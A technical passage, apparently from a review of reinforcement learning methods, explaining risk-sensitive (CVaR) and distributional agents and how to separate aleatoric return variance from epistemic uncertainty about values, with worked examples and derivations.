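$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here F<sub>Z</sub><sup>−1</sup>(τ) is the quantile at level τ. With 200 learned quantiles and α = 0.1, the agent averages the lowest 20 for each action and picks the action with the highest average. With α = 1, it averages all 200 and gets the ordinary mean. For the two policies at the start of this section, CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1 for the first and −3 for the second, so the cautious agent avoids the second. CVaR also avoids the main objection to variance. A gamble that pays 0 or 10 never scores below 0 for any α, so the agent never prefers a certain payoff of 0 to the gamble.

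Hoel and colleagues trained simulated cars with different values of α to cross a busy intersection. With α = 1, collisions ended 1.7 percent of the runs, and crossing took 33 seconds on average. With α = 0.5 the figures were 0.6 percent and 37 seconds, and with α = 0.1 they were 0.2 percent and 45 seconds.

Hoel and colleagues use a small example to show that training once with α = 1 and lowering α afterwards, though convenient, can go wrong. In the first state, the agent can leave or continue. If it continues, it chooses between a gamble and a certain payoff. These payoffs reproduce the thresholds they report: 0 for leaving, −1 or 5 with equal probability for the gamble, and 1 for the certain option. The gamble has a mean of 2, so a risk-neutral agent continues and gambles. For α of at least 0.5, the gamble's CVaR is 5 − 3/α, which falls below 1 when α is below 0.75 and below 0 when α is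 below 0.6.

| α, lowered after risk-neutral training | CVaR of the gamble | Choice in the first state | Choice in the second state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Continue | Gamble | −1 or 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | Continue | Certain payoff | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | Leave | (not reached) | 0 |

In the last row, the agent leaves with nothing although it could have had 1 for certain. It leaves because the distribution it learned for continuing is that of the gamble. That distribution is correct for the risk-neutral policy, but the cautious agent would never take the gamble. Training with α = 0.5 from the start would give the right distribution, a certain return of 1. Hoel and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier driving study that lowered α after training. That study did find fewer collisions, so lowering α after training can help in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

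Retraining doesn't remove the time inconsistency described in the previous section. Suppose a draw pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a guaranteed 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. With α = 0.5, an agent that chooses after the draw prefers the guaranteed 1, because the CVaR of the gamble is 0. Before the draw, the worst half of all runs are those in which the draw will pay 0. They average 2 if the agent plans to gamble after a 0, and 1 if it plans to take the guaranteed payoff. So picking the action with the highest CVaR in every state doesn't necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole run.

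### A distribution of outcomes, not of beliefs

Once training has converged, the learned distribution describes how returns from a state vary, not the agent's beliefs about their mean. Bellemare and colleagues say that it captures the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. Dabney and colleagues also distinguish it from uncertainty in the estimated value. The learned distribution for the coin in the first section therefore keeps its two spikes, however many tosses the agent has seen. A later section discusses whether the spread earlier in training can guide exploration.

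Even a converged distribution can be wider than the real one. The Atari emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used is deterministic, yet C51 often learned broad, bell-shaped distributions. Some of this spread reflects information the agent cannot see, such as the memory that affects the exact timing of a reward in *Pong*. But Bellemare and colleagues attribute the bell shape to the fixed bins, and a short calculation supports this. The bins are 0.4 apart, so splitting a point between two neighbours adds a variance of up to 0.04. If this happens at every update and γ is 0.99, the added variance can accumulate to about 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a return that is certain.

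### Value Flows and Stochastic Actor-Critic

In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replace bins and quantiles with a flow, a network that gradually turns a random number drawn from a normal distribution into a sample of the return. They train the flow so that its samples satisfy the distributional Bellman equation. They estimate return variance by averaging the squared slope of the final return with respect to the initial random number. This estimate is exact if the flow only shifts and stretches the normal distribution.

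For other shapes, the average squared slope is higher than the true variance, by a standard inequality for normal variables. The difference can be large when the distribution of returns has separate peaks. For example, suppose a flow turns numbers below −0.05 into 0 and numbers above 0.05 into 1, with a straight ramp between them. Its returns have a variance of about 0.24, but its average squared slope is about 4.

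Dong and colleagues use the estimate only to weight the training data. Transitions with a high estimated variance get up to twice the weight of others, because they reason that noisy returns need finer predictions. The agent still chooses actions by their mean return. On 62 benchmark tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, the success rate was on average 1.3 times that of earlier methods. A well-tuned weighting raised the success rate by 60 percent on two tasks studied more closely. In a separate test with an 11-state machine-replacement problem, the agent ranked actions by CVaR and learned the best cautious policy.

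The paper's statements about epistemic uncertainty conflict. The main text calls return variance aleatoric, and the limitations section says it remains unclear how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with this method, but an appendix describes the method as identifying "epistemic uncertainty". The main text is right, because the flow models the spread of returns and the method doesn't estimate how far off the mean might be. *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer flow-based method that also models the return distribution. It aims to reduce the variance of the training targets, which is noise in the learning process and not a measure of risk.

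In *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026), the critic learns the distribution of the reward plus the discounted *mean* value of the next state and action, rather than the full return distribution. Apart from a bonus for random behaviour, the variance of this distribution is the first term of Sobel's recursion, without the variance carried over from later steps. The method is meant to reduce overestimation, which arises because a policy favours actions whose values the critic happens to overestimate. The algorithm subtracts β times the one-step standard deviation from both the critic's targets and the actor's objective. These penalties accumulate as the targets pass from state to state, so the agent also becomes risk-averse. In a navigation test with one training run per setting, agents with a higher β went around a danger zone that others crossed.

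The algorithm had the best final score on four of nine control tasks, using one critic while its competitors used two. But it is sensitive to β. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 tripled the score on one task and lowered it from 266 to −78 on another.

Özalp does not estimate epistemic uncertainty and argues against penalising it, because an agent should explore unfamiliar actions rather than avoid them. A variant that took the lower of two critics' estimates, a common way to penalise epistemic uncertainty, did worse on eight of the nine tasks. But the uncertainty Özalp calls aleatoric also includes instability in the targets while the policy and critic are still changing. This instability occurs even in deterministic environments and fades if the policy and critic settle, so part of the measured spread comes from unfinished learning rather than chance.

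## The case for tracking uncertainty about expected value, and the equations that propagate it

Suppose an agent has taken one route a thousand times, with an average return of 5, and another route twice, with an average of 4. If it always picks the higher average, it will never take the second route again, even if that route's true average is 8. The agent needs to know how far its estimate of 4 could be from the true average, which the posterior variance of value measures. Return variance doesn't measure this, because a route's return variance is the same after two trips as after a thousand.

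An agent that learns by trial and error can use its uncertainty about expected value to decide where to explore. Many agents explore by making occasional random moves. In *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018) argue that such agents can take exponentially long to find the best policy. For example, if reaching the only reward takes 20 correct choices between left and right, an agent moving at random reaches it about once in a million runs. An agent that tracks how uncertain each value estimate is can deliberately head for unfamiliar states, even when they are many steps away.

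An agent that must decide from fixed records and cannot experiment needs the same quantity to recognise when its estimates are unreliable. Luis and colleagues use one algorithm for both purposes, adding a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the estimated value when the agent should explore and subtracting it when the agent should be careful.

Both uses rely on the posterior variance of value going to zero as the agent gathers enough relevant data, while return variance settles at a positive constant wherever outcomes are random. In the start-state example of Benyamine and colleagues, observing 100 stays and 100 departures reduces the posterior variance of value from 3.45 to about 0.01, while the return variance levels off near 1.13. An agent that explored wherever return variance was high would keep returning to this state even after it had almost nothing left to learn about the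 state's value.

### Bayesian Q-learning

A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a policy afterwards. Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, replaced the single estimate of each Q-value with a probability distribution. They assume that the return from each state and action follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. The agent stores four numbers for each pair: its estimate of the mean, a weight λ that counts how many observations the estimate is worth, and two numbers, α and β, that describe its beliefs about the variance. Its uncertainty about the mean μ is then

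$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}$$

The second factor is the return variance that the agent expects. Each observed return adds 1 to λ. If returns have a variance of 4, the second factor settles near 4, while the uncertainty about the mean falls to about 0.4 after 10 returns and 0.04 after 100.

To choose an action, the agent calculates the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an action's expected return before choosing. Suppose action A's expected return is known to be 5, and action B's is equally likely to be 0 or 8. If the agent learned that B's was 8, it would switch to B and gain 3. If it learned that B's was 0, it would stay with A and gain nothing. The value of information for B is therefore 1.5. The agent adds this to B's mean of 4 and tries B, because the total of 5.5 is higher than A's 5. If B's expected return were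 equally likely to be 2 or 6, the total would be 4.5, and the agent would stay with A.

B has an even chance of being the better action in both cases, so a rule based only on that chance would treat the two cases alike. Dearden and colleagues also tested such a rule, and the value-of-information rule did best throughout their experiments. It gives no bonus to an action whose average return the agent already knows, however noisy the individual returns are.

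The weak point is how the agent updates its beliefs. The formula above requires complete returns, but after one step the agent has seen only one reward and the next state. It has to estimate the rest of the return from its beliefs about the next state, which are also uncertain. Dearden and colleagues also treat the beliefs about different states as independent, although they concede that this is probably false, since the Bellman equation relates the states' values. *Model Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) instead represents uncertainty about the environment's parameters and derives the distributions over Q-values from it. The uncertainty Bellman equations also start from uncertainty about these parameters.

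### Parametric variance

In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) studied the error in values calculated by an agent that estimates transition probabilities and rewards from data and treats the estimates as exact. They derived approximate formulas for the bias of a calculated value and for its variance, which O'Donoghue and colleagues call parametric variance. The formulas give confidence intervals around the value. Mannor and colleagues checked them against a large database of mailings and purchases from a mail-order catalogue firm.

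Bias arises because a value isn't a linear function of the transition probabilities. In the start-state example, every probability x of staying is equally likely, so the posterior-mean model (the single environment obtained by averaging transition probabilities over the agent's beliefs) has x = 0.5. The value in that model is 1.82, but the average value across the possible environments is 2.56, because a few environments with x near 1 have very high values. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, an earlier conference paper by the same group, uses a second-order approximation. Here, a second-order correction raises 1.82 to 2.22, a little over half the way to 2.56. The approximation improves as data narrow the agent's beliefs.

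### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues wanted a recursion that an agent could learn with the same machinery as the value itself. Three things make a Q-value uncertain: the mean reward of the next step, the probabilities of the next states, and the values of those states. The agent can assess its uncertainty about the first two from its data on that one state and action. O'Donoghue and colleagues combine them in a local uncertainty, ν:

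$$\nu(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_{sa}) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(P_{s'})}{\mathbb{E}[P_{s'}]}$$

Here μ<sub>sa</sub> is the unknown mean reward, P<sub>s′</sub> is the unknown probability of moving to s′, and Q<sub>max</sub> is the largest size a Q-value can have. The means and variances are over the agent's beliefs. The uncertainty Bellman equation passes this local uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones:

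$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \bar{P},\; a' \sim \pi}\big[u(s',a')\big]$$

The expectation follows the policy π in the posterior-mean model P̄. With a discount factor, γ² multiplies the last term, as in Sobel's recursion. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that u is never below the posterior variance of the Q-value. They prove the bound by working backwards from the end of the episode, where both quantities are zero, and showing that if it holds at one step, it also holds at the step before.

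The theorem assumes that the agent cannot return to a state within an episode and that mean rewards lie within a known range. Treating each state at each time step as a separate state satisfies the first assumption.

The bound can be very loose, because it uses Q<sub>max</sub> in place of the actual values of the next states. In an episode of ten steps, with rewards between −1 and 1 and two possible next states at each step, Q<sub>max</sub> is 10. After 100 visits to every state and action, the local uncertainty is at most about 2 by the paper's formula for tables of states. Over ten steps this adds up to a variance of about 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5. The average of 100 complete returns would have a standard error of at most 1.

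### Why variances add and standard deviations don't

The usual alternative in 2018 was to give the agent a bonus at every step, proportional to the standard deviation of its estimate there, and to add up the bonuses along the path. This overstates the uncertainty unless the errors are perfectly correlated, which is the only case where the standard deviation of their sum equals the sum of their standard deviations. Independent errors partly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. Their cross terms average to zero, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

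O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One gives a single reward with variance σ². The other leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. After n attempts at each action, the uncertainty about the total is σ²/n for both. Adding variances along the chain gives this answer, whereas adding standard deviations gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

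This is √H times the true standard deviation of σ/√n. The agent would have to take the chain H times as often to make the two bonuses equal. In a simulation with ten states, averaged over 500 runs, the single reward was better by 1 on average, and the agent that added variances soon settled on it. The agent that added standard deviations took much longer and had far higher regret, meaning reward lost compared with the best policy.

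The theorem rules out repeated visits because the argument assumes independent errors. Suppose the agent visits one state ten times and receives the same unknown mean reward each time, and its belief about that mean has variance v. If the estimate is too high once, it is too high all ten times, so the true variance of the total is 100v. The recursion adds ten variances and gives 10v, so u is no longer an upper bound. Treating the ten visits as ten different states satisfies the theorem, but only by assuming that the ten rewards are independent.

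### The Atari result

For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to the DQN network to learn u. They estimated local uncertainty from the features in the network's last layer, using a formula that gives a low number if the agent has often seen similar features. For each action, the agent drew a random value from a normal distribution with mean Q and variance proportional to u, then took the action with the highest draw. This method, known as Thompson sampling, favours actions that have high estimated values or are poorly understood.

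DQN scored higher in 51 of 57 games when it used this rule instead of random exploration. Its median score rose from 79% to 95% of a human baseline, and to 126% in a version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. A version with step-by-step bonuses scored 77%. The games break the theorem's assumptions, since states recur and the policy keeps changing. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic.

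These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The distributional agents in the previous section had higher median scores while still exploring at random, so overall Atari scores are weak evidence about exploration. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a better test because rewards in that game are rare. After longer training, the 150-step version scored about 3,000 points in it. O'Donoghue and colleagues knew of no one-step method that had learned anything useful in that game.

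### The exact equation

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replaced the upper bound with an equality. For a known reward function, the posterior variance of value, U, satisfies

$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim \bar{P}}\big[U(s')\big]$$

with a new local uncertainty (also written u, but different from the u above):

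$$u(s) = \operatorname{Var}_{\bar{P}}\big[\bar{V}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M}\big(V_M(s')\big)\big]$$

V̄ is the average value across the environments M that are possible under the agent's posterior, and V<sub>M</sub> is the value in one of them. The first term measures how much the next state's average value varies in the posterior-mean model, which includes variation from both chance and the agent's ignorance of its environment. The second term is the variance due to chance alone in each possible environment, averaged over those environments. The equation subtracts the second term from the first, so an agent that knows its environment exactly has a local uncertainty of zero, however random that environment is. The next section derives the equation from two return-variance recursions.

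Luis and colleagues assume, as before, that states never recur within an episode. They also assume that the unknown transition probabilities of different states are independent.

They give an example in which an agent reaches a middle state with probability 0.6 or 0.7, and from there reaches a payoff with probability 0.4 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally likely. A payoff of 100, without discounting, reproduces the variances they report. The middle state is then worth 40 or 50, with a mean of 45 and a variance of 25.

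| Quantity at the start state | Earlier bound | Exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| Local uncertainty | 5.06 | −0.56 |
| Passed back from the middle state (0.65 × 25) | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Total | 21.31 | 15.69 |

The earlier bound, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, replaced Q<sub>max</sub> with average values but still comes out 36 percent too high. The value of the start state is the probability of reaching the middle state times the middle state's value, so the middle state's variance of 25 should be multiplied by the square of that probability, which averages 0.425. Both the earlier bound and the exact equation multiply it by 0.65 instead. The exact equation compensates by lowering the local term, which can therefore be negative even though the total is a variance.

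In practice, the agent samples several environments from its beliefs, calculates the values in each, and estimates both terms from the sample. The assumptions seldom hold exactly, so the resulting variances can be negative. Luis and colleagues usually prevent this by setting negative local terms to zero.

### Tests in grid worlds

They first tested the equation in DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent drops one row per step and chooses between left and right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01 divided by the number of rows, and the only positive reward is 1, in the bottom right corner. An agent that relies on its early experience therefore learns to go left. Each method ran for 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds per grid size, and estimated its uncertainty from five sampled environments. The agents chose the policy that maximized mean value plus one standard deviation.

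With the exact equation, the agent found the reward soonest and had the lowest total regret at every grid size. The agents that used the earlier bound or the plain variance across the five samples came next, followed by posterior sampling. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one possible environment per episode and follows the best policy for it. Luis and colleagues tuned their own method for this test, though, allowing local terms as low as −0.05 because that improved the results.

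The second test had seven connected rooms with 181 cells, and 5 percent of moves didn't go as intended. The agent started in the middle room, with a reward of 0.01 at the start, 0.1 in the leftmost room and 1 in the rightmost. The exact equation again gave the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes of 40 steps, with ten seeds. This result is more informative than the first because the agent can revisit cells, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

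The exact equation's advantage is less clear with neural networks. On a simulated pendulum that earns rewards only near the upright position, it outperformed the earlier bound at all three noise levels, but an agent that averaged its ensemble's estimates and added no bonus also performed strongly. In their extended paper, Luis and colleagues found that the theoretically correct local terms were often around 0.001, too small to train a network on, so they used the variance across the ensemble's Q-values instead, which makes the result an upper bound again.

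### Ensembles with fixed random priors

An agent can also estimate the posterior variance of value without a model of the environment, by training an ensemble of value networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. Something must make the predictions differ where the agent has no data. If the agent has never received a reward, every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, and the estimated variance will be close to zero even in states the agent has never visited.

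Osband and colleagues solve this in their 2018 paper by adding to each network's output the output of a second network, called a prior, whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the first network until the sum of the two fits the data. Where the agent has plenty of data, the sums agree because each trainable network has learned to cancel its own prior. Where it has little data, the priors still affect the sums, so the sums differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that training on randomly perturbed data with a random prior gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, but they have no such proof for deep networks.

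Each network must also use its own prediction of the next state's value in its temporal-difference target. Suppose five networks value the next state at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which gives a variance of 4, and the current state always leads to it with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the current state's value is 0.9 times the next state's, so its variance should be 0.81 × 4, or 3.24. If each network uses its own prediction, the five estimates become 1.8, 3.6, 4.5, 5.4 and 7.2, which have the correct variance. If all five use the average prediction, they all learn 4.5 and their variance falls to zero, although the agent has learned nothing about the next state.

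Osband and colleagues prove a related result for agents that learn a mean and a variance for each value. If such an agent minimises the squared difference between random draws from its own distribution and independent draws from the target's, the loss is lowest when the agent's variance is zero, because any spread in its own draws adds to the error. They point out that most attempts at the time to apply variational inference, a common way of approximating a posterior, used this loss.

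The posterior variance must also shrink as data accumulate, which rules out dropout, another popular method. Dropout switches off random units in a network, and some researchers interpret the resulting variation in the network's output as uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, this variation is the same whether the agent has seen a dataset once or a thousand times.

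Their agent picks one network at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, so it can pursue a distant goal to which that network assigns a high value. They tested ensembles of 20 networks on grids like DeepSea with up to 60 rows. Only the ensemble with priors solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows, whereas the time required by random exploration doubles with each added row. In a task where the agent must swing up a pole on a cart and is penalized for every movement, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive total reward. Ensembles without priors and a leading distributional agent both failed.

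### Does the spread settle down?

An ensemble that trains on its own predictions could in principle drift forever. van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, study an idealised version of the process. Their operator takes a distribution over Q-values, applies the ordinary Bellman update to each possible set of values, and adds random noise ε to represent what the agent doesn't know locally:

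$$Q_{\text{new}} = R + \gamma T Q_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

R holds the rewards and T the transition probabilities under a fixed policy. They prove that each application brings any two distributions closer together, so the process converges to the same distribution from any starting point. If the noise averages to zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. Its covariance matrix Σ satisfies a recursion of its own:

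$$\Sigma = \gamma^2\, T\, \Sigma\, T^{\top} + \Sigma_\varepsilon$$

This is related to the uncertainty Bellman equation, but it also tracks how errors in different Q-values are correlated. For example, if two actions lead to the same state, their Q-values are too high or too low together. The spread is proportional to the local noise, so it goes to zero as data remove that noise.

The theorem guarantees that the spread converges, but the result can be the wrong size. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and receives the same unknown reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 times the reward, so its variance should be 100 times the reward's. The recursion gives only 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times, because the operator draws new noise at each update, as if each step had a different unknown reward. This is the "resampled" kind of uncertainty from the first section. An ensemble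 whose members each keep their own estimate of the reward would give the correct factor of 100.

The framework also shows that Thompson sampling leads to the overestimation described in the previous section, where the agent's average estimate is higher than the true value of its policy. In a small test environment, the bias disappeared when the agent used one sample to choose the action and a second, independent sample to estimate its value.

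### Learning from fixed records

The relevance of the data matters most for agents that cannot experiment. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out over time. A cautious operator replaces it early, so the records contain almost nothing about worn machines. Millions more records from the same operator would leave an agent just as unsure about what happens if it delays replacement.

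A common precaution is to train many value networks and use the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage object that this ignores how the estimates for different actions vary together. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 according to both networks, but the lowest estimates are 0 and 0, a combination neither network produced, and they value the policy at 0. Chenreddy and Delage instead define a set of plausible combinations of values for each state, such as an ellipsoid around the networks' average, and use the combination that gives the policy its lowest value.

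They trained agents on datasets of different sizes from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking operators. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a reference policy. The results are averages over the three kinds of operator.

| Environment | Smallest dataset, lowest estimate | Smallest dataset, ellipsoid | Largest dataset, lowest estimate | Largest dataset, ellipsoid |
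|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 76 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 97 | 98 | 104 |

The ellipsoid helps most when data are scarce. With a hundred times as much data, the difference nearly disappears in three of the four environments, which is expected if the sets shrink as the agent learns more.

The method has the weakness Osband and colleagues warned about, because all networks learn from one shared target. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge in a footnote that their loss can reduce the distribution to a single point, and they suggest early stopping or fixed priors to prevent this. Uncertainty about later states reaches earlier ones mainly as a penalty inside the target. For the ellipsoid, the penalty at each step is proportional to a standard deviation, so penalties add up along a path as the exploration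 bonuses did. If errors at different steps are independent, an agent that plans far ahead will be more cautious than its data justify.

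## How the two equations are related, with a worked example

The law of total variance holds at every state an agent can reach, so the agent can get the posterior variance of a state's value by subtracting the average return variance from the total predictive variance. Sobel's recursion can compute both of these variances if the agent's beliefs and its environment meet two conditions. Under those conditions, the exact uncertainty equation of Luis and colleagues is the difference between two return-variance equations.

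### Subtracting one recursion from the other

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and knows the reward for each state and action, but not the transition probabilities. It never visits a state twice in one run, and its beliefs about different states are independent, so evidence about one state doesn't change its beliefs about another.

The probability of any particular run is a product, with one transition probability for each step. Each of these belongs to a different state, so they are independent under the agent's beliefs, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Those averages are the transition probabilities of the posterior-mean model. The agent's prediction for its next run is therefore the same as the distribution of runs in that model, and so are the mean and variance of the return. Sobel's recursion, run on the posterior-mean model P̄, gives the total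 predictive variance T:

$$T(s) = \operatorname{Var}_{\bar P}\big(r + \gamma \bar V(s')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\big[T(s')\big]$$

Here V̄ is the average value across the possible environments, which under these conditions is also the value in the posterior-mean model.

If the agent could return to a state, the same unknown probability would appear twice in the product, and the average of its square is larger than the square of its average. In the start-state example, where every probability x of staying is equally likely, the agent should assign a probability of 1/3 to staying twice in a row, but the posterior-mean model assigns 1/4. Sobel's recursion on that model gives a variance of 1.125, while the total predictive variance is 5.67. Subtracting the average return variance of 2.21 from 1.125 would give −1.09, but a variance can't be negative.

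The recursion also holds inside each possible environment M, with that environment's own probabilities and values. Averaging it over the agent's beliefs gives the average return variance A:

$$A(s) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}_M\big(r + \gamma V_M(s')\big)\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\big[A(s')\big]$$

The last term uses independence again. It starts as the average of the product of the probability of moving to s′ and the return variance from s′. That variance depends only on states that come later in the run, so the agent can average the two factors separately.

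The posterior variance of value, U, is T minus A. Subtracting the second equation from the first, term by term, gives

$$U(s) = \Big\{\operatorname{Var}_{\bar P}\big(r + \gamma \bar V(s')\big) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}_M\big(r + \gamma V_M(s')\big)\big]\Big\} + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\big[U(s')\big]$$

On average, a known reward contributes the same amount to both variances in the braces, so it cancels. Factoring γ² out of both then gives the exact equation from the previous section.

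Luis and colleagues prove the equation another way, starting from the variance of the ordinary Bellman equation, but rely on the same two conditions. They also extend it to unknown rewards by adding the variance of the agent's belief about the next mean reward to the local term, assuming the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions are independent.

All three recursions follow the transitions of the posterior-mean model and differ only in the local term.

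### Two agents and one prize

The example problem has two moves and no discounting. From state s0, an agent reaches s1 with known probability 0.5, and otherwise the run ends with a return of 0. From s1, the agent wins 10 with probability p, and otherwise gets 0. Agent One believes that p is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Agent Two knows that p is 0.5.

For Agent One at s1, the return variance is 100p(1 − p), which is 16 for both possible values of p, so its average is also 16. The value is either 2 or 8, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. The total variance is 16 + 9 = 25, the same as for a prize of 10 that the agent expects to win half the time.

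At s0, each recursion adds a local term to half of its figure at s1, because the agent reaches s1 half the time. For the total, the next state's average value is 5 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a local term of 6.25. For the average return variance, the next state is worth 2 or 0 in one environment and 8 or 0 in the other. These have variances of 1 and 16, and the local term is their average, 8.5.

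| Agent One at s0 | Local term | Half of the figure at s1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total predictive variance | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| Average return variance | 8.5 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Posterior variance of value | −2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

In every column, the third figure is the first minus the second.

We can check the sums by treating the two environments separately. The chance of winning from s0 is 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other, so the return variances are 9 and 24, which average 16.5. The values of s0 are 1 and 4, and their variance is 2.25.

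*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) turns this check into an algorithm. The algorithm draws environments from the agent's posterior and computes the value and the return variance in each, using Sobel's formula for the return variance. It then averages the return variances to get the aleatoric part and takes the variance of the values to get the epistemic part. This needs only the law of total variance, so it also works when the agent can revisit states. However, it requires solving linear systems for every sampled environment, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. In a grid world where random pushes move the agent off course, the epistemic part always became small as the data grew, while the aleatoric part was larger when pushes were more frequent.

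For Agent Two there is only one possible environment, so the average return variance is simply the return variance.

| | Average return variance | Posterior variance of value | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent One at s1 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Agent Two at s1 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Agent One at s0 | 16.5 | 2.25 | 18.75 |
| Agent Two at s0 | 18.75 | 0 | 18.75 |

### Why the local term can be negative

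The value at s0 is half the value at s1, which has variance 9, so the variance at s0 is a quarter of that, or 2.25. The recursion instead passes back half of 9, or 4.5. As in the previous section's example, a negative local term removes the excess of 2.25.

The upper-bound equation does not remove it. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) defines the local term as the variance, across the agent's beliefs, of the expected reward plus the average value of the next state. Agent One knows the probabilities at s0, so the local term there is 0 and the equation gives 4.5, twice the correct figure. The original bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues is even looser. With 10 as the largest possible Q-value, its local term at s1 is 36 and it gives 18 at s0, eight times the correct figure.

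The extra 2.25 in Zhou and colleagues' bound is part of the total variance, but it comes from chance. Whether the agent reaches s1 affects the return much more if s1 is worth 8 than if it is worth 2, so the one-step variance averages 8.5 across the two environments but is only 6.25 when computed from the average value of 5. The bound counts this difference of 2.25 as epistemic, so it implicitly splits the total of 18.75 into 14.25 from chance and 4.5 from epistemic uncertainty. The correct split is 16.5 and 2.25.

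The relative error grows as s1 becomes harder to reach. If the known probability of reaching it is q, the posterior variance at s0 is 9q² and the bound is 9q, so the bound is too high by a factor of 1/q. At q = 0.1 it is ten times too high, and an agent that explores by this bound will overrate states where its ignorance seldom affects the outcome. At q = 1 the two are equal. Luis and colleagues show more generally that the excess disappears if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, or if the agent has nothing left to learn.

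### Linked beliefs

Subtracting the average return variance from the posterior-mean model's return variance can give the wrong posterior variance when beliefs about different states are not independent. Suppose the same unknown p governs both moves in the example, so the agent reaches s1 with probability p and then wins with probability p. The chance of winning from s0 is now 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34, but the posterior-mean model still gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That model's return variance is 18.75, while the true total predictive variance is 22.44. The average return variance is 13.44, so the subtraction gives 5.31, but the actual posterior variance is 9.

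An agent that stores a separate estimate for every state avoids this problem, but a neural network usually does not, because what it learns in one state changes its predictions in others.

The same issue affects agents that simulate runs with an ensemble of learned models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compares picking a network at random at every step with picking one at the start and keeping it for the whole run. Picking at every step amounts to sampling from the posterior-mean model and removes any link between steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that their independence assumption matches this practice. In the example with one p for both moves, picking at every step would give the wrong total of 18.75, while keeping one network per run would give the right one.

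Keeping one network also lets the agent separate the two kinds of uncertainty by applying the law of total variance to the simulated runs. In the paper's tests on four simulated control tasks, the choice of simulation method made little difference to performance. This result is weak evidence about the variances, because the planner ranked actions only by their mean predicted reward.

### What the total leaves out

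The two agents have the same total at each state. They also predict the same distribution of returns, with a one in four chance of winning 10 from s0, so any function of that distribution has the same value for both. They differ in what they would learn. A single win from s1 raises Agent One's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.68 and lowers its posterior variance there from 9 to 5.76, but leaves Agent Two's estimate and posterior variance unchanged. This difference matters when an agent can consult a mentor, as a later section discusses.

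Agent Two knows more than Agent One, but its average return variance is higher in both s1 (25 against 16) and s0 (18.75 against 16.5). This is because Agent Two knows that p = 0.5, the value at which the outcome at s1 is most random, while Agent One has ruled that value out. A low aleatoric figure therefore doesn't show that an agent understands its environment.

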